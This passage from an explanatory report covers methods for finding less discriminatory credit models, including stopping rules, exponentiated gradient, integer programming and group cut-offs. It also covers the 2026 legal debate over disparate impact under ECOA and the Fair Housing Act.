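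$$\int_0^{V_t}(1-\theta)^{-t}\,d\theta=\frac{(1-V_t)^{-(t-1)}-1}{t-1}.$$

In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Setting the expression equal to $1/\delta$ and solving for $V_t$ gives the formula.

The bound holds at every $t$ at once, so the firm can check its results after each model, but this guarantee makes the bound looser. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound after 60 models is 0.113, whereas a firm that had committed in advance to exactly 60 models could use 0.049. If the smallest gap stays at 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.001, the rule ends the search after about 450 models.

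Hays and colleagues tested the rule on data about income, employment and mortgages, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 people from each data set and trained 5,000 models of each type on each sample. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from one more was hundredths of a percentage point. Under the rule, training generally continued for tens of models past the ideal stopping point, and for longer with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. Training about four million models cost an estimated \$165, but a lender with millions of records would pay far more per model.

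The guarantee was less reliable than intended. It concerns the true gap, but the firm sees only a measured one, so the proof also assumes that when a new model takes the lead, the true gap falls on average by no more than the measured gap. The paper prints this inequality backwards, and its plots checking the assumption use the same reversed version. The true expected gain should exceed the bound in at most 5 per cent of runs, but in the experiments it did so in up to 38 per cent of runs with ordinary learners, although never on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues attribute this to how they simulated the population and expect the assumption to hold in practice.

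Even when the guarantee holds, it only means that more retraining by the same procedure is unlikely to help. A firm that always trains for accuracy might stop after 450 models even though a single model trained with a fairness penalty would have a much smaller gap. The firm can combine the two methods to get more varied models to choose from. Hays and colleagues also retrained models with Fairlearn, without naming which of its algorithms they used, and set a limit of 0.2 on the gap in selection rates. On the income data, the average gap for logistic regression hardly changed, from 0.098 to 0.100, as expected with such a loose limit. But the standard deviation of the gap rose from 0.010 to 0.046, while average accuracy stayed the same. Some of this spread comes from differences between the 45 samples, but a firm picking the best of 60 models would probably still find a much smaller gap among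 the Fairlearn versions.

Many candidate boosted-tree models can be produced with less computation by reusing trees. Boosting adds one small tree in each round. In *RashomonGB*, Hsu, Brugere and colleagues train several alternative trees for each round and build models by choosing one from each. With ten alternatives in each of five rounds, 50 small trees produce 100,000 models, whereas ordinary retraining would produce ten models from the same number of trees. *RashomonGB* reports that this improves the selection of fair models. However, the models share many of their trees, each one still has to be checked for accuracy, and the method can't prove that no better model exists.

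### Separate cut-offs for each group

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged but changes how the lender uses its scores. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 0.5, and approves 50 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 70 of 100 in group 0. Ten people in group 1 have a risk of 0.55, and ten in group 0 have a risk of 0.45. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.6 for group 1 and lowers it to 0.4 for group 0, it approves those ten people in group 1 and refuses those ten in group 0, so both approval rates become 60 per cent. Each of these 20 changed decisions adds 0.1 expected mistakes, so closing the 20-point gap raises the expected error rate by only one point.

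Exponentiated gradient would look for this same solution. With groups of equal size, its best response when $\lambda=10$ uses cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4. If the scores are accurate and the lender is allowed to use group membership, the lender can find the best pair of cut-offs in seconds without retraining. If the scores are poor for one group, moving the cut-offs can't supply the missing information.

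Using separate cut-offs requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Two people with the same risk of 0.55 get different answers because one is in group 1 and the other isn't. US fair-lending law also prohibits direct discrimination by race or sex, which makes openly using separate cut-offs legally dangerous. FaiRS, by contrast, needs the protected attribute only during training.

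### What exponentiated gradient can rule out

Exponentiated gradient also produces a lower bound on disparity, much as an integer programming solver does. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and any mixture $Q$ within the loss tolerance,

$$\text{disparity}(Q)\ \ge\ \text{disparity}(Q)+\lambda\bigl(\text{loss}(Q)-\epsilon\bigr)\ \ge\ \min_h\Bigl[\text{disparity}(h)+\lambda\bigl(\text{loss}(h)-\epsilon\bigr)\Bigr].$$

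The first inequality holds because $Q$ doesn't exceed the tolerance, and the second because no mixture can do better than the best single model at a fixed multiplier. The base learner computes the right-hand side in each round. In the three-model example with a tolerance of 0.206, a multiplier of 18.9 gives a lower bound of 0.0067. A mixture attains this disparity, so exponentiated gradient can't give a stronger bound. The best single model has a disparity of 0.01, and an exact search over single models could prove that this is the minimum among them.

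The bound is valid only if the learner finds the true minimum. An inexact learner introduces an error of unknown size, as it does with the duality gap. This error makes the bound too high, so the lender may rule out a model that exists. Neural networks, boosted trees, and logistic regression used for yes-or-no decisions are not guaranteed to find the minimum. A run with one of them can show that a better model exists by finding it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

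One way around this for simple classes is to use an exact learner. According to Arslan and colleagues, recent algorithms can typically find the optimal small tree for a real data set in seconds, and a version that accepts weights could serve as the base learner. Another way is to give each round's training problem to an integer programming solver and use the solver's lower bound in place of the learner's result. The bound on disparity is then valid even if the solver runs out of time, though it may be loose.

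### Choosing a method

| Method | Models it handles | Can it prove that no better model exists? | Cost | One model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Any learner that accepts weights | Only with an exact learner | Tens to hundreds of training runs | Not for yes-or-no decisions |
| Integer programming | Linear classifiers, scoring systems, decision diagrams | Yes, for the class and data searched | Minutes to hours, even on small data sets | Yes |
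| Enumeration | Small trees with yes-or-no features | Yes, if the list is complete | Seconds to minutes for a million trees | Yes |
| Random retraining | Any | No | Tens to hundreds of training runs | Yes |
| Group cut-offs | Any existing score | Only for cut-offs on that score | Almost none | Yes, but it needs the group |

This literature seems to lack a direct test of FaiRS against an exact solver, with the same models and the same tolerance. Such a test would show how much disparity the approximate learners fail to remove. Until then, the choice between methods has to rest mostly on what each can do in principle.

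For a large model such as a boosted ensemble, exponentiated gradient is the best starting point, because exact methods are impractical at that size and random retraining isn't designed to reduce the gap. A lender that needs a single model for yes-or-no decisions can use the grid search version. A lender that already retrains its models many times for other reasons can apply the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues with little extra work, preferably including some fairness-penalised models among the candidates.

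An auditor who has to show that a simple scorecard could not have been less disparate needs integer programming, or enumeration if the model is a small tree. Both also suit a lender that wants a model people can read. Exponentiated gradient can still help by supplying a starting model, since Gillis and colleagues note that integer programming solvers do better when they start from one that already meets the limits. Group cut-offs make sense where the law allows decisions to depend on group membership. Elsewhere, they still give a quick estimate of how much of the gap they could close for a given score if the lender were allowed to use them.

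## What can a found model prove to a regulator or a court?

If a search finds a model with about the same loss as a lender's and a smaller gap between groups, the lender could have avoided at least part of its disparity. One such model can be enough to decide a disparate impact case. A search that finds no such model proves much less, though it may satisfy a regulator who asks only whether the lender made a reasonable effort. Disparate impact liability ended under the main federal credit regulation in July 2026, but it remains in housing law and in some states.

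### How a loss tolerance stands in for business necessity

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe three steps in a disparate impact case. A refused applicant first shows, for example, that the lender approves women less often than men. The lender can answer that the disparity is necessary for a legitimate business goal, such as predicting default with reasonable accuracy. The applicant can then rebut this defence with an alternative that would serve the lender's goals equally well and have less disparate impact.

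FaiRS turns the last step into an optimisation problem, in which the lender's model is the benchmark and the limit on loss represents "equally well". In the earlier example, the benchmark had a loss of 0.200 and a gap of 0.12, while Model B had a loss of 0.206 and a gap of 0.01. Model B is a less discriminatory alternative at a 5 per cent tolerance but not at a tolerance of zero. The doctrine doesn't specify a tolerance, so the applicant has to argue that an extra loss of 0.006 makes no real difference to the business.

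The safest course for a plaintiff is to set the tolerance to zero and look for a model at least as accurate as the lender's. The COMPAS audit found models with smaller racial gaps and slightly lower test losses than COMPAS, so nobody would have to defend a tolerance in that case. If no such model is found, the lender's own conduct may help the plaintiff. A lender that lets a model's performance decline by 2.5 per cent before retraining it will struggle to argue that a 1 per cent decline is intolerable. The lender may still argue that the decline would reduce its profit too much, since average loss is only a rough measure of profit.

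### Showing that a better model exists, or that none does

A plaintiff needs only one good alternative, and how they found it hardly matters as long as its loss and disparity gap stay about the same on new data. The lender must also be able to use it, so a plaintiff would do better to offer a single model or an averaged score than a randomized mixture of models.

A lender trying to prove that no alternative exists has a much harder task. Even if it proved that no logistic regression has a smaller gap, the plaintiff could still try boosted trees.

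### The case for a duty to search

In the usual order of proof, the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative, although the lender has the applications, the repayment records and the model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that the law should require the lender to search for one. According to the paper, if a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less impact almost always exists, but a developer is unlikely to find it without looking. The paper reasons that it makes little sense to call the first model necessary if the lender could have found the second with reasonable effort, so a lender that pleads business necessity should have to show that it made a reasonable search before using its model.

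Under a duty to search reasonably, the lender would not have to prove that no better model exists. It could show which class it searched, how much loss it allowed, how small the duality gap became and how the result performed on new data. A stopping rule could help justify ending the search. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. A search that removes one input at a time from a model with 40 inputs, for example, tries only 40 alternatives, and removing an input changes little if others carry similar information.

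### Why measured accuracy and disparity are not enough

Laufer and colleagues support searching for less discriminatory algorithms but show that a good result on existing data is not enough to define one. Suppose a lender developed its model on 1,000 past borrowers and has since used it on 500 new applicants. A plaintiff proposes a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, plus all 500 new applicants. Such a rule exists if no two people have identical files. It makes no mistakes on the past borrowers and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless to the lender.

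A court would reject this rule, but Laufer and colleagues point out that it can't be clearly separated from ordinary machine learning. A standard nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case, also makes no mistakes on its own training data. Developers normally detect overfitting by testing on data they kept back. In a lawsuit no data are kept back, because the plaintiff can build the alternative after seeing all the data.

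Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to apply a standard of reasonableness and ask how an alternative would probably perform in future. An alternative that is much more complex than the lender's own model may perform worse on new applicants, since simpler models tend to generalise better. This favours searches within a restricted class, such as the logistic regressions in the COMPAS audit, over searches that can set each person's prediction separately. A court could also have the lender withhold a random share of its records until the plaintiff has committed to a model, so that the model can be tested on data not used to find it. That would deal with overfitting, but it wouldn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

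What counts as an alternative may also depend on the court's purpose. Laufer and colleagues distinguish between establishing past discrimination, preventing it from continuing, and giving firms a reason to avoid it in the first place. A court can reasonably use all the data now available when it orders a lender to change its model. Before holding the lender liable for past refusals, though, it might ask whether the lender could have found the alternative with the data it had then.

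Laufer and colleagues also show that group sizes and default rates restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, although lower-disparity classifiers exist in most reasonable settings. Finding one without losing performance is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But they argue that this is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice. In their tests, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparity on new data, in some cases without reducing performance. A lender could therefore cite the hardness result to explain why it didn't find the least disparate model, but not as a reason to skip looking for a less disparate one.

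### What lenders do

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 participants for a study published in 2026. Most relied on removing one input at a time, and few described anything more thorough. Some modelling teams accepted no loss of performance, and one participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

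Every regulated lender in the study had a fair-lending team, but executives could overrule it. One engineer said an executive may decide that an alternative isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk. Some firms measured performance by AUC, some by plain accuracy and others by a forecast of dollars lost. Several participants wanted the regulator to name an acceptable loss of performance.

One institution compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If the model didn't widen the historical difference, the institution considered the fair-lending risk low. This approach assumes the existing difference is justified. It also skips the third step of disparate-impact doctrine, which is to check whether another model would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap in approvals.

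Lenders often have to test for disparities without knowing anyone's race. Many estimate race from surnames and addresses, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had indicated was acceptable for testing. A search based on these estimates minimises an estimated gap, which can be far from the true gap. In the extreme case where everyone has a 50 per cent estimated chance of belonging to the group, weighting people by these chances gives every model a gap of zero. A plaintiff who later obtains better data may therefore find a different gap.

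### Why lenders keep group data out of training

Exponentiated gradient requires each borrower's group during training because it uses the group to set the penalties for the learner's predictions. Many lenders won't allow this, even if the finished model doesn't use the group as an input, because they fear a claim of disparate treatment, which means taking a protected characteristic such as race or sex into account in a decision. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can factor demographics directly into building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

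Many firms keep demographic data from their modellers. A separate compliance team tests the finished model and, if the result is bad, may tell the modellers to change it without showing them the analysis. One firm gives modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits the number of runs, because someone who ran the tool 150 times could use the results to infer the demographic data.

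Exponentiated gradient is hard to use with such a firewall. The compliance team could compute the labels and weights and share only those, but modellers could use them to work out the groups. In the ten-applicant example at $\lambda=5$, a borrower who repaid has a weight of 7 in group 1 and 3 in group 0, so a modeller who knows the outcome can infer the group from the weight. The compliance team would have to do the training itself.

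There is a serious argument that this training is disparate treatment. In the earlier example of a model that can't see group membership, the default-risk cut-off at $\lambda=5$ was 0.6 for a file with a 75 per cent chance of belonging to group 1 and 0.4 for a file with a 25 per cent chance. Two applicants with the same risk of 0.5 then get different answers because one file looks more like group 1's. At $\lambda=20$ the cut-offs are only 0.525 and 0.475, but applicants whose risk falls between them are still treated differently for the same reason. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), considers it intentional discrimination to base lending decisions on a neutral characteristic chosen for its correlation with a protected one. An applicant whom the new model refuses could argue that the training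 did the same thing with many characteristics at once.

A lender can argue in its defence that the finished model gives applicants with identical files the same score, whatever their race. The Office of Legal Counsel itself reasons that a decision made without taking account of a protected characteristic doesn't violate the Act, because it would be the same if that characteristic were different. The dispute is then whether using group data in training counts as taking account of the characteristic in each later decision. The lender can add that nobody has a right to be scored by the old model when many others are equally accurate, and that the training was meant to reduce a disparity, not to exclude anyone.

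Both sides can draw on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court employment case. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Training a new model before anyone has applied under it looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. Even so, the decision doesn't clearly permit a design that assigns costs to individuals by race.

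In its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB abandoned disparate impact partly because of a related concern that such liability may lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no examples. The interviews mostly support the opponents, since many firms went to great lengths to keep group data away from modellers. But firms that chose the fairest of thousands of candidate models also used group data, at a later stage.

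The CFPB's rule may make group-aware training riskier. Under *Ricci*, an employer can defend a race-conscious step by showing a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. If credit law does not impose disparate-impact liability, a lender loses that defence for loans outside housing.

### The law in December 2026

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published an amendment, effective 21 July, that deletes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognise one. The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion on 12 June in an opinion for the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act. In 2018, the Office had informally advised the CFPB that the opposite reading was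 reasonable, but courts then still deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

| Type of claim | Can it rest on disparate impact? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage lending, under the Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Federal enforcement of ECOA | Not under the current rule |
| Private lawsuits under ECOA | Unsettled |
| State law | Yes in some states |

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this covers only intentional discrimination, because the Act has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law or "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. Opponents of this reading point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. They also note that ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive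 damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional.

Their best argument from precedent may rest on another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one on home loans. That section doesn't mention effects either, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that ECOA has no neighbouring provision about effects to support the same reading.

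Appellate support for disparate impact claims under ECOA is limited, although Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact. According to comments summarised by the CFPB, the Ninth Circuit has held that the Act allows these claims, while the D.C. and Sixth Circuits have only assumed that it does. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the defendants in a disparate impact case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the court to reject all such claims under ECOA. According to the Chamber's case page, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the court ruled that the lower court had not abused its discretion.

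Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the CFPB's rule doesn't settle private lawsuits. The rule may still protect lenders, because ECOA shields a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes that rule down.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They argue in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. Two of the plaintiffs are companies: BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and other clients, and SolasAI, which develops software. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and the written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts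 association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

State law still gives lenders a reason to search for less disparate models. A consumer advocate and an industry commenter told the CFPB that some state laws recognise disparate impact, as the Fair Housing Act does. The industry commenter added that lenders would therefore have to keep checking the effects of neutral policies. An anonymous commenter predicted little change in how banks organise this work.

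That prediction may be too strong, because interviewees said federal examinations pushed their firms to search for less disparate models far more than lawsuits did. An examiner could ask a lender for a record of its search without having an alternative model. A private plaintiff usually has to go to court to get the lender's data, and then has to find a better model.
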